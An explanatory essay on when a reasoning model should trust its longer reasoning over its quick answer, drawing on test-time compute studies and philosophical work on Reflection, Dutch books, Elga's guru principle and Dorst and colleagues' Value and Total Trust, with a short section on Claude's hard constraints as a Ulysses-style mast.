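# When a model should defer to its own longer reasoning

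## What it means to defer to one's own longer reasoning

A language model can answer a question immediately, or it can write out its reasoning first and then answer. The two answers sometimes differ. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but around 85 to 90% right when it reasoned at length. So on some of them, the model answers 2 immediately but gives a wrong number after longer reasoning.

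More reasoning generally improves answers, as Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, but accuracy can peak and then decline as the reasoning gets very long, which they call overthinking. The practical problem is knowing when to accept the answer from longer reasoning. Philosophers call accepting it deference: you defer when you let another judgment, here your own after more thought, fix your belief or decision.

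### Reasoning models and their settings

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes as it reasons towards an answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write this text before it answers. The text's length is measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the reasoning behind one response can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Producing them uses test-time compute, which is computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model.

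A model can spend more computation on a problem in two ways. Sequential scaling makes one chain of thought longer, while parallel scaling runs many separate attempts and combines them, for instance by majority vote. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether later computation builds on earlier results, as it does in sequential scaling. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) constructs problems about whether points in a network connect, on which one long chain has an exponential advantage over many short ones. Deference to oneself has its plainest meaning in sequential scaling, because a single chain of thought contains an earlier view and a later one.

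Users mostly control how much a model reasons through reasoning effort, a setting that makes it reason more or less before and between its actions. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max". Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* describes its setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the setting governs tool use as well as thinking. Users cannot switch reasoning off on some of the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the level "none", and Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests to disable thinking, so even a quick answer from either model follows a little reasoning. More effort does not always improve results. On the physics questions in *CaveBench* (2026), moving from low to high effort raised one model's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered another's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

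In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Longer reasoning can raise a model's credence in its answer from 0.6 to 0.8 without changing the answer.

### Three things people call deference

Suppose a model is asked whether a clause in a lease lets the tenant leave early. Its quick answer is yes, with credence 0.6.

A model whose quick answer is yes might reason at length, conclude no, and adopt the second answer. It is then deferring to an answer it has already produced. Whether it should do so depends on how often its longer reasoning is right in similar cases where the two answers disagree.

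The model might instead adopt the answer it expects to reach. If it expects, from experience with similar leases, to end up at 0.3, it seems odd to stay at 0.6 in the meantime. Under a principle called Reflection, your credence in a claim, given that your future credence will be r, should be r. (The next section covers exceptions.) Deferring in this way avoids the longer reasoning, but it is only as reliable as the forecast of where that reasoning would lead. Often the model can forecast little. If it thinks it equally likely to end at 0.9 or at 0.3, the average is 0.6, which is already its credence, so Reflection requires no change.

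A model might instead let the longer run make the decision. Say the tenant wants to give notice today, and a permitted notice scores +1, a forbidden one −1 and no notice 0. If the model's credence that notice is permitted is 0.6, sending it now is worth 0.2 on average. If the longer run decides, half the time it ends at 0.9 and sends a notice worth 0.8 on average, and half the time it ends at 0.3 and sends nothing. That averages 0.4, twice as much, provided those later credences are accurate. So a model can have a strong reason to hand over the decision even when it has no reason to change its belief.

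That gain must be weighed against the extra reasoning it requires. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) defines the value of continuing as the chance that the final answer will be right, minus the chance that the present answer is right, minus a penalty for the tokens in between. Stopping can therefore be correct even when continuing would raise accuracy. The decision also depends on the present answer, so forecasting only whether the chain will end well is not enough. For example, if two chains each have a 50% chance of ending right, but their present answers have a 75% and a 25% chance of being right, the first should stop and the second should continue.

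### Repaired and spoiled answers

Take 100 questions. The quick answer is right on 60 and the longer answer on 70. The obvious reading is that longer reasoning fixed ten mistakes, and it is nearly always wrong, because reasoning also breaks things. Here it repairs 18 answers and spoils 8:

| | Longer answer right | Longer answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer right | 52 | 8 | 60 |
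| Quick answer wrong | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Exactly one of the two answers is right on 26 questions, and on 18 of those, or 69%, it is the longer one. That is the figure that bears on deference when the two disagree, and the totals of 60 and 70 do not contain it. Ten repairs and no spoiled answers would give the same totals, and the longer answer would then deserve complete trust in every such case. So would 40 repairs and 30 spoiled answers, where it would be right only 57% of the time. (If a question has more than two possible answers, the two can also differ and both be wrong, which lowers the longer answer's share of the disagreements further.)

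The table also shows that whether a model should defer depends on how likely its quick answer is to be right. Reasoning corrected 18 of 40 wrong answers (45%) and changed 8 of 60 right answers to wrong ones (about 13%). If r is the first rate, s is the second, and p is the chance that a given quick answer is right, the longer answer is right with probability p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r. This is larger than p only when p is below r/(r + s), which is 0.77 here. If both rates held for every question, the model would do better to keep a quick answer that had a 90% chance of being right.

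Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, measured how often further reasoning changed wrong answers to right ones, and right to wrong, in two small open models working on school and competition mathematics. They paused each chain of reasoning every 256 tokens, took an answer, and compared it with the answers after four continuations of another 256 tokens each. On average, a continuation corrected 26.6% of wrong answers for Qwen3-8B and 18.9% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It made 1.4% and 1.9% of right answers wrong, respectively.

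Further reasoning spoils only a small share of right answers, but right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than four to one in the DeepSeek runs, so the rates work out at roughly one spoiled answer for every two repaired, close to the invented figures of 8 and 18. The break-even point r/(r + s) is still about 0.91 for DeepSeek and 0.95 for Qwen3, so only an answer with a higher chance than that of being right would be better off without the next 256 tokens. Even these figures slightly understate the case for reasoning. Chu and colleagues found that it did less damage to correct answers that had held steady over the last few checkpoints, so the spoiling rate is probably lowest for the answers a model has most reason to keep.

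### Why long answers are more often wrong

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, which seems to be decisive evidence against long reasoning. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that on MATH, a collection of competition problems, wrong answers average more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds the same pattern even among complete responses well short of the token limit, so responses being cut off does not explain it.

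Hard questions produce both long chains and wrong answers. Imagine 50 easy questions on which a model always uses 2,000 tokens and gets 45 right, and 50 hard ones on which it always uses 8,000 and gets 20 right. The right answers then average about 3,800 tokens and the wrong ones about 7,100. This difference doesn't show that length did any harm, and with only 2,000 tokens the model might have got none of the hard questions right. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to hold the question fixed, and they have three main ways of doing so.

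*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) had four models answer each question 20 times and compared the shortest chain with the longest. Harder questions took more tokens, up to 2.9 times as many, but among chains for the same question, the shorter ones were usually more accurate. In the most extreme case, one model averaged 63.4% on competition mathematics with its shortest chains and 28.9% with its longest.

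A bad start can explain that gap better than difficulty, which cannot explain it at all. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, drew 128 samples per problem, found the same pattern, and traced the long responses mostly to a critical mistake near the beginning. When they kept only the first fifth of a wrong response and had the model continue from there, it was in most cases already much less likely to succeed than if it had started again. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) supports this explanation, since it found that the share of failed steps in a chain tracks accuracy more consistently than length does. The pattern also varies across questions. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length matters mainly on questions that the model solves some of the time, and on those questions chains much shorter than the typical correct one also do worse. These findings help in choosing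 among finished attempts, but they help little in deciding whether to stop a chain early, because a chain that went wrong in its first paragraph won't have reached a correct answer halfway through.

With **imposed budgets**, the experimenter sets the amount of reasoning and gives the model the same questions at every setting. Gema and colleagues used instructions ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", with a number of tokens added for some models, and compared average accuracy across budgets. They also took five samples per question without imposing a budget and ranked them by length. The two methods can give different results. On fruit-counting questions with five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest unforced samples, but imposed budgets produced no such fall. Most of the drop therefore probably came from whatever made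 some chains long, rather than from the length itself. This evidence is not conclusive, because models followed the requested budgets only loosely. A stricter method, budget forcing, blocks the marker that would end the reasoning and inserts the word "Wait", or cuts the reasoning off at a maximum length. The extra text may not resemble what the model would have written had it chosen to continue.

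In a forced-answer experiment, the experimenter interrupts a chain of reasoning, makes the model answer immediately, and compares that answer with the one the full chain reaches. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence, starting from the answer with no reasoning at all. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on only 32% of queries. On the other 68%, the longer reasoning used more tokens and returned the answer the model already had. Because the two answers share the same question and the same opening of the chain, this design comes closest to directly measuring how many answers longer reasoning corrects and how many it spoils. Chu and colleagues used a version of it.

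Accuracy among unfinished chains can fall even when no answer changes. Suppose four chains are running and three have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. If two of those three finish, only one of the remaining two is right, and accuracy falls to 50%. Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from real changes by following the same chains from one budget to the next. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains dropped by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains still running had gained 8.5 points, but the removal of finished chains lowered accuracy by 16.8. The gain within chains was positive in all eleven combinations of model and setting, though in one of them the uncertainty was wide enough to include a loss. Forcing an interrupted chain to answer is also somewhat artificial. When such a chain also gave an answer without being forced, both answers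 were right or both were wrong in 85.7% of cases.

### Scoring credences

Accuracy ignores how confident the model was in each answer, and a model cannot use the break-even rule above unless it can tell an answer that is 90% likely to be right from one that is 60% likely. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims turn out true. For example, about 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated model gives credence 0.7 are true. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a forecaster who assigns every claim the overall share of claims that are true is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish likely claims from unlikely ones.

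The Brier score measures the accuracy of a model's credences. Each claim's score is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and these scores are averaged over all the claims. A perfect score is 0, and a constant credence of 0.5 scores 0.25. When longer reasoning moves a model's credence in a claim from 0.6 to 0.8, the score for that claim improves from 0.16 to 0.04 if the claim is true and worsens from 0.36 to 0.64 if it is false.

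## Ulysses and the drunk driver: distrusting a future self

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors onto the rocks. He knew that while he listened, he would believe that steering for the rocks led to peace and happiness, so he had his crew tie him to the mast beforehand. He could predict his later opinion, but he didn't count it as evidence about where to steer.

Reflection appears to forbid this. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle in 1984, and in symbols it is

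P(A | Pₜ(A) = r) = r

where P is your credence now, Pₜ is your credence at some later time t, and the bar means "given that". On the supposition that tomorrow you will be 25% confident of rain, you should be 25% confident of rain. If you don't know where you will end up, your present credence has to equal the average of the credences you might reach, each weighted by its probability, as in the lease example.

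### The betting argument

Van Fraassen's original argument was that anyone who violates Reflection will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) borrows David Christensen's case of Bob, who expects that by midnight he will be drunk and confident that his driving is perfect.

Put some invented numbers on it. At six in the evening Bob gives himself a 50% chance of getting drunk. If he does, his credence at midnight that he is fit to drive will be 0.9, and if he stays sober it will be 1. But Bob at six thinks that if he ends up at 0.9, the chance that he really is fit to drive is only 0.2, where Reflection requires 0.9. A bookie who knows nothing that Bob doesn't can now offer him three trades, each at a price he considers fair when he makes it:

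1. At six, Bob sells the bookie a ticket for $20. It pays $100 if he is fit to drive at midnight. The sale stands only if his midnight credence is 0.9, and otherwise the bookie gets the $20 back.
2. Also at six, they bet $35 each on whether his midnight credence will be 0.9. Bob bets that it will.
3. At midnight, if his credence is 0.9, Bob buys the ticket back for $90.

| | Bob drunk, credence 0.9 | Bob sober, credence 1 |
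|---|---|---|
| Ticket sold for $20, bought back for $90 | −$70 | $0 |
| Side bet | +$35 | −$35 |
| Total | −$35 | −$35 |

His loss is the same whether or not he is fit to drive, because after the third trade neither side owes the other the $100. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives the general formula for the loss. If you assign probability d to later having credence r, and your present credence given that you reach r is n, you lose d(r − n) times the stake, which here is 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35. If n is higher than r, the bookie takes the other side of every trade.

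Bob could avoid the loss by raising his credence at six from 0.2 to 0.9, but that would be mad. The problem arises at midnight, when he is drunk and pays $90 for a ticket he values at $20 when sober. It would be more sensible for him to leave his wallet and car keys with somebody else before the first drink, much as Ulysses did. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected to such betting arguments in general, on the grounds that the victim will see the loss coming and refuse the first bets, but Briggs thinks Brian Skyrms has answered them.

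Even van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, no longer relies on betting arguments, because they bring in a theory of decision that may be too simple. He asks us to imagine a weather forecaster who at six in the evening announces a 50% chance of rain. Whatever new readings arrive overnight, the forecaster's manual for updating will lead to a figure below 20% by eight the next morning. We can see that something is wrong with the 50% without considering any bets. Van Fraassen concludes that your present opinion must lie within the range of opinions you think you may later hold, and he derives the 1984 formula from this for people with precise credences.

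The forecaster is a persuasive example because he endorses his manual. Bob reaches 0.9 by drinking, which he would not endorse as a method.

### The forgotten meal

Drink damages judgment, but William Talbott found a counterexample that needs only an ordinary memory. You are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you are certain of it. In a year you will have forgotten this dinner, though you will remember that you ate spaghetti about one night in ten, so your credence that you ate it tonight will be 0.1. Reflection then tells you to doubt the spaghetti in front of you. (The dish varies with the philosopher. Briggs has spaghetti, Elga has sushi and van Fraassen has a croissant.)

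Van Fraassen defends the Reflection principle without amending it. He argues that if you lose control of your mind, what you then say is not your opinion. A person talking in their sleep, or repeating what a hypnotist planted, is not expressing a view. Reflection covers only your genuine later opinions, so it no more applies here than it would if you expected to be dead.

If you will still be in control, integrity requires you to commit to changing your mind only for good reasons. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism. The scientist isn't a materialist, but will have exactly that deficiency for the next five years. It would be odd for the scientist to predict the conversion the way people predict going grey. The right response is to say "forewarned as I am, I shall take good care", and then to discount any sudden sympathy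 for materialism. In the croissant case, van Fraassen suggests that a year from now you should have no definite opinion about any particular breakfast, only about how often you ate croissants.

The appeal to integrity is good advice to someone who can follow it, but it helps Bob less, because at midnight he will sincerely believe that he can drive and may well act on that belief. If his belief doesn't count as an opinion, Reflection still holds, but only because van Fraassen has excluded the case from its scope, and Bob still has to work out which of his later states to exclude. His opinions don't stop being his own at any particular glass, and van Fraassen himself wonders about the middle of the dinner, after the aperitif and some of the wine.

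### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs instead uses conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, to limit the principle. Under that rule, when you learn E and nothing more, your new credence in A should be your old credence in A given E, which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). Qualified Reflection requires you to match your later credence only if you are certain that you will update by conditionalization and that whatever you take as evidence will be true. With a few idealizing assumptions, such as that you know your own present credences, Qualified Reflection follows from the axioms of probability. Bob and the spaghetti eater both fail the first condition.

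Hardly anyone is certain of both things. So Briggs also offers a version with a correction in it, called Distorted Reflection:

P(A | Pₜ(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Here Dᵣ is how far you expect r to overshoot what your evidence will support, given that you end up at r. For Bob it is 0.7, which lowers 0.9 to 0.2. This formula also follows from the probability axioms. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which is useful because it breaks a quantity that is hard to estimate into parts that are easier to estimate.

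The correction for an unreliable future self is often small. In an example of Maher's, you are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. You also know he is eloquent enough to make you certain of whatever he tells you, even if he is guessing. If you end up certain of heads, there is a 90% chance that he knew and a 5% chance that he guessed correctly, so your present credence in heads, given that later certainty, should be 0.95. You will be overconfident, but you should still mostly trust what Persi tells you.

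Dᵣ can also vary with the conclusion. Briggs notes that you may well have reasoned properly from good evidence if you come to believe a hard-to-test hypothesis to degree 0.45, but have more likely made a mistake if you come to believe it to degree 1. A model could likewise trust its longer reasoning when it arrives at a credence of 0.7 but not when it arrives at certainty.

Reflection still applies when you dislike the belief you expect to hold. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but who knows that most small-town scientists come, with good reason, to doubt their discoveries within three months. Briggs argues that if she expects true evidence and a rational response to it, she should lower her credence today, before any bad news arrives. A model that knows careful analysis usually lowers its first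 estimates is in the same position, as long as the analysis is sound.

Bob still loses his $35, and Briggs has to explain why that doesn't count against him. It is incoherent to believe both that it is raining and that it isn't, since no possible world makes both beliefs true. But someone who believes that they hold two such beliefs is only self-doubting, because there are possible worlds in which they do hold them, and they may have good evidence that they live in one.

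To tell the two apart in a betting argument, Briggs takes the bets a person actually makes and asks how they would do in every possible world, including worlds where the person would have bet differently. Suppose Bob stays sober. The bookie cancels the ticket, and Bob loses $35 on the side bet. Suppose instead that he got drunk but had made only those two bets. He wins $35 on the side bet and keeps the $20 for the ticket, so if he is unfit to drive he finishes $55 ahead. In reality a drunk Bob would have bought the ticket back and lost, but because of what drink does to him. Since his bets at six could have made money, they don't show that he is incoherent at six, only that he suspects, correctly, that he will be incoherent later.

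Two other analyses agree that the betting argument for Reflection fails. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, counts a person as incoherent only if the bets they accept would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The arguments for the probability axioms pass this test, but the one for Reflection doesn't. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that someone who violates Reflection but updates by conditionalization faces no sure loss once we drop some dubious assumptions of infallibility. Mahtani leaves open whether a betting argument for conditionalization works, while *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* finds that anyone who updates by a different rule can still face a sure loss.

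### Information and judgment

Bob and the spaghetti eater both have reason to violate Reflection, but they need different remedies. Elga points out that you defer to a weather forecaster's information because she knows everything relevant that you know and more. You also defer to her judgment, meaning how she forms opinions from what she knows. A forecaster may have excellent information but be drunk, or be sober but lack something you know.

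If you defer on both counts, you treat her as an expert. For any claim H, and any set of credences P′ that she might have,

P(H | she has P′) = P′(H)

Now suppose you have secretly been seeding the clouds, and she puts the chance of rain at 5%. You shouldn't adopt her 5%, but if you trust her judgment you shouldn't ignore her either. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru:

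P(H | she has P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is the information that you have and she lacks.

This deals with the forgotten meal. Your later self assigns a probability of 0.1 to your having eaten spaghetti on that date, but might assign 0.99 given that you had a vivid experience of eating it at the time. Your later self has forgotten the meal but is still a good judge. Spohn (2023) lists tiredness, brainwashing and prejudice alongside forgetting as reasons not to treat a future self as an expert. For forgetting and other changes for the worse, Spohn proposes a second, backward-looking principle, and argues that the resulting generalization of Reflection is not a special case of deferring to an expert.

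Becoming a guru doesn't help Bob much, because even if you remind him at midnight of everything he knew at six, including how much he planned to drink, he will still say he is fit to drive.

When a model reasons for longer about the same prompt, it normally gains judgment but no information. It works out what follows from the lease and its training, both of which it already had when it gave its quick answer. If it searches the web or runs code, it also gains information. Briggs's conditions therefore don't fit a model well. Conditionalization describes someone who learns new facts and already sees everything that follows from the old ones, so they would never need to think for longer. Researchers have proved a form of self-trust for reasoners who discover consequences gradually, which the section on the logical inductor covers.

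When longer reasoning turned correct answers to the fruit-counting questions into wrong ones, the model still had all the information it started with but used it badly. Those failures are therefore closer to Bob's than to the spaghetti eater's.

A long run can lose information too. A model can take in only so much text at once, and software that keeps one working for hours may replace the older text with a summary. Suppose the tenant had attached an email in which the landlord agreed to let them leave early, and the summary leaves it out. Reasoning from the lease alone, the model concludes that leaving early is probably forbidden, with credence 0.3 that it is allowed. It would be better to put the email back and ask again, as the guru formula suggests, than to accept the 0.3 or discard all that work. If the answer changes sensibly once the email is back, the reasoning was probably fine and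 only lacked a fact.

Losing track of time causes a subtler problem. Elga imagines that you are waiting for a train without a watch. You are 50% confident that it will ever come, and certain that if it does, it will come in exactly one hour. After 55 minutes you can't tell whether the hour has passed, so your confidence drops to, say, 40%. You could have predicted that drop from the start, but it would have given you no reason to begin at 40%. You should instead be guided by the credence you would have after 55 minutes if you knew that 55 minutes had passed. A model that has lost count of the approaches it has tried might likewise give up on a proof without good reason.

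### When deference is partial

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even to a good advisor. He will believe his forecaster if she is confident that it will snow tomorrow, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, he will decide that she has gone crazy. He adds that even a perfect advisor doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you can't be certain that you know how to pick one. An advisor may also doubt herself, as the modest experts in the next section do.

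Elga declines to give a general answer to how much you should trust an imperfect advisor, which he thinks would be about as hard as saying when evidence supports a hypothesis. But he does argue that when you disagree with someone whose judgment is as good as yours, you should think the two of you equally likely to be right. Suppose you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races. You watch one together, and you are confident that Horse A won while she is equally confident that Horse B did. If it were reasonable for you to be 70% sure that you were right, you would have gained some evidence that you are the better judge just by disagreeing with her, which Elga finds absurd.

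A model could make the same mistake when its longer answer contradicts its quick one. It could attribute the difference to overthinking, keep the quick answer, and count the episode as another case of overthinking. Eventually it would have many recorded cases of longer reasoning going wrong, even though nobody had checked any of the answers. It needs a set of past disagreements where someone knows which answer was right, like those in the previous section's table.

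### Claude's mast

Anthropic has tied its Claude models to something like Ulysses's mast. The constitution it published for them in January 2026, and uses in training, mostly explains the reasons for good conduct and leaves the model to apply them. But it sets hard constraints for a few very high-stakes cases, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is supposed to stay firm against any seemingly compelling argument for crossing one of these lines, including arguments it came up with itself. It may grant that an argument is interesting and plausible, and still decline. Anthropic thinks the stakes in these cases are so high, or the real exceptions so rare, that a fixed response is worth its drawbacks.

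Ulysses' ropes restrained his actions without changing his opinions, and these constraints work in much the same way. To follow them, Claude only has to think that its own conviction is poor evidence on this subject. It can think so without finding a flaw in the argument, or even believing there is one. This is self-doubt in Briggs's sense, and it is not incoherent.

A model that follows a rule regardless of the arguments against it will sometimes reject a sound argument. If crossing the line were ever right, and the model correctly reasoned its way to that conclusion, it would still refuse to act on it. The constitution acknowledges this problem, stating that Claude may encounter cases where a constraint feels wrong or even is wrong.

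The reply depends on how often a convincing argument of this kind would be sound. Suppose that one situation in 10,000 is a true exception, which the model always recognizes, and that in 1% of the others, an error in its reasoning or a manipulative user produces an equally convincing argument. That gives about 100 bad arguments for each good one. Even if the model became ten times harder to fool, there would still be about ten, so it would be wrong about ten times in eleven when it acted on such an argument. That error rate is intolerable when the action is helping with a weapon.

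With an ordinary rule, the same arithmetic favors listening to arguments for breaking it. If one situation in ten is a real exception, then in 10,000 situations the model meets 1,000 sound arguments and 90 bad ones, so a convincing argument for breaking the rule is right about 92% of the time.

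## Experts who doubt themselves: deference as handing over decisions

A model that has reasoned about a lease for an hour might put the probability that the lease lets the tenant leave early at 0.7, and still be unsure whether good reasoning supports 0.7. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert modest if it is less than certain that its own opinions are the ones to defer to. Experts can include objective chances and your own future credences, as they do in Pettigrew and Titelbaum's *Deference Done Right* (2014). Nobody can defer to a modest expert in the way that Reflection requires, even though modesty seems a good quality in an advisor.

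### Why Reflection breaks down

Dorst and colleagues use an example with two possible worlds, a and b. Suppose the lease permits leaving early in a but not in b. The expert is whoever has the credences that careful reasoning supports, and you know that her credence in a is 0.7 if a is actual and 0.4 if b is. An expert whose credence is 0.7 is modest, because she thinks there is a 30% chance that b is actual, in which case the right credence in a is 0.4.

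Suppose you learn that the expert's credence in a is 0.7. That happens only in world a, so you should be certain of a, but Reflection requires your credence to be 0.7. The same conflict arises with any modest expert. If you suppose that the expert has a particular set of credences, you are certain that those are the expert's credences, but a modest expert who has them is not. So you can't satisfy Reflection if you leave open any chance that the expert is modest.

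The best-known repair goes back to Ned Hall and David Lewis in 1994. Write π for your credences, P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for a particular set of credences she might have. New Reflection is the principle that

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A | P = ρ)

This applies Elga's guru principle to a single piece of information, that her credences are the expert's. An expert with credence 0.7 in a would become certain of a on learning this, so you become certain of it too.

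But New Reflection leaves her opinions before she learns it almost unconstrained. Suppose the expert instead puts a at 0.2 if a is actual and at 0.8 if b is:

| Actual world | Your credence in a | The 0.7/0.4 expert's | The reversed expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If you learn that the reversed expert's credence in a is 0.2, you become certain of a. She would too if she learned that her own credences were the expert's. So you satisfy New Reflection, even though you know that she leans towards whichever world isn't actual. Dorst and colleagues call her an anti-expert.

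### Letting the expert decide

Their own proposal is that you defer to someone when you would rather have any decision made on their opinions than on yours. They compare it to giving someone power of attorney, and they call the principle Value. A decision problem is a finite set of options, each with a payoff in every world. You value an expert if, for every decision problem and every option O in it,

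E_π(S) ≥ E_π(O)

where S is the strategy of doing whatever her credences recommend, and E_π is the average payoff according to your credences. She uses your payoffs, so only her opinions differ from yours.

If a bet on which world is actual pays +1 when you are right and −1 when you are wrong, then at 50-50 you expect 0 from either side. In world a, the reversed expert expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 from betting on a and +0.6 from betting on b, so she bets on b and loses. In world b she bets on a and loses again. Letting her choose your bet therefore guarantees you a loss of 1, whereas the 0.7/0.4 expert picks the right side in both worlds and always wins 1.

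Value also explains why Bob, the drinker, lost $35. At six o'clock he would never let his midnight self decide about the car, so he doesn't value his later credences. Dorst and colleagues prove that a bookie can guarantee you a loss using two fixed sets of options, each of which lets you decline to bet, if and only if you don't value your later credences.

### Trust and Total Trust

A single bet was enough to disqualify the reversed expert, but nobody can check every possible decision in this way. So Dorst and colleagues looked for an equivalent condition on credences. They begin with Simple Trust:

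π(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t

If you learn that the expert is at least 70% confident of something, you should be at least 70% confident of it too. The words "at least" avoid the problem with Reflection, because they allow you to end up more confident than she is. Trust extends this to her conditional credences:

π(q | p ∧ [P(q | p) ≥ t]) ≥ t

In 2020 Dorst had conjectured that Trust and Value are equivalent. Two of his co-authors, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, then used a computer to find a counterexample with three worlds:

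| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the bet | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Expert's credences in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Expert's credences in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Expert's credences in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Your credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |

You trust this expert in the sense just defined. But she would take the bet in every world, and you expect it to lose money. Trust misses the problem because it covers only claims that are true or false, and this bet has three different payoffs. Total Trust covers any quantity X, where E(X) is the expert's estimate of it:

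E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every X and every threshold t

Here you know that she estimates the payoff at 0.3 or more, but your own estimate is still below zero, so Total Trust fails. Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert if and only if you value her.

You can check the two-world examples by hand, starting from 50-50. The 0.7/0.4 expert is always at least 0.4 confident of a, so learning that leaves your credence at 0.5, which is high enough. If you learn that her confidence meets a threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.7, you know that a is actual, and your credence rises to 1. Her credence in b is 0.3 or 0.6, and the same reasoning applies. With two worlds, any quantity is a fixed amount plus a stake on one of them, so passing for a and for b is enough for Total Trust. The reversed expert fails because she is at least 0.8 confident of a only in world b, so learning that she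 is that confident lowers your credence in a to 0.

The result depends on your prior. If you had started at 0.3, you would already know that the first expert is at 0.4 or above and would disagree with her, so you would not totally trust her.

Total Trust also doesn't require your credence to equal the average of the credences she might have. Here that average is (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55, yet you are right to stay at 0.5 while letting her decide. The reversed expert's average is 0.5, the same as your credence, but that doesn't make her trustworthy.

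The mismatch can still cost the expert money. If a bookie sells the first expert a ticket that pays $1 in world a, at whatever price she thinks it is worth, she gains 30 cents in world a and loses 40 cents in world b, an average loss of 5 cents. Value doesn't exclude this, because it concerns fixed options, and here the price changes with her opinion. Dorst and colleagues doubt that such losses show irrationality, but the losses would still matter to a model whose trading partners could see the conclusion of its reasoning before naming a price.

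### How an expert may doubt herself

Dorst and colleagues also describe the experts who can earn this kind of deference. Each set of credences the expert might have must be an average of the credences she would move to on learning that this set is hers and the other sets she thinks she might have. Your own credences must be an average of all the sets she might have.

The expert at 0.7 meets this condition. She would be at 1 if she learned that hers were the right credences, the alternative is 0.4, and 0.7 is halfway between the two. The reversed expert at 0.2 doesn't meet it, because any average of 1 and 0.8 is at least 0.8. So an expert can allow for the possibility that she reasoned badly by moving towards what she would otherwise have concluded, but not past it.

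In an online comment, Kenny2, a professor of logic and philosophy of science at the University of California, Irvine, praises the trust principle but doubts the idea behind it, that some people might be experts. The mathematics doesn't need that idea, because Total Trust only relates your credences to another set that you don't know yet. If that set is a model's own later credences, modesty means that the model will then be unsure what its credences are. A model that writes "about 70%" without knowing what odds it would accept is modest in this sense.

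Some people have imprecise credences, meaning that their opinions fit a range of probabilities rather than a single value. *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences* (Molinari, 2024) extends the idea of deferring to whoever would decide better to include such people. It assumes that experts are certain of their own opinions, so it doesn't cover experts who doubt themselves.

### Expecting the expert to be more accurate

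You totally trust an expert exactly when you expect her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure, such as the Brier score, is reasonable if everyone expects their own estimate to score better than any other particular estimate. Molinari (2023) proves this more directly in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, using measures that add up the bad bets a set of credences would lead to, both losing bets accepted and winning bets refused.

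The condition needs to cover every measure because longer reasoning can improve one measure and still lead to a worse decision. In one of Dorst and colleagues' examples, your credence in a claim is 0.4. Half the time, longer reasoning will take you to 0.9, and the claim is then true in 80% of cases. The other half of the time, you will stay at 0.4, and the claim is always false. Longer reasoning improves your expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.165. But suppose someone offers you a ticket for 85 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true. You would refuse it now, but after reasoning your way to 0.9 you would buy it, although it is worth only 80 cents.

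If the price is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1, letting the longer run decide earns 11.75 cents on average, compared with 8 cents if you decide now. So a better Brier score is a good reason to hand over a batch of decisions that need varying levels of confidence, but not a decision that needs 85% confidence, where the longer run's overconfidence leads to bad choices.

### Good's theorem

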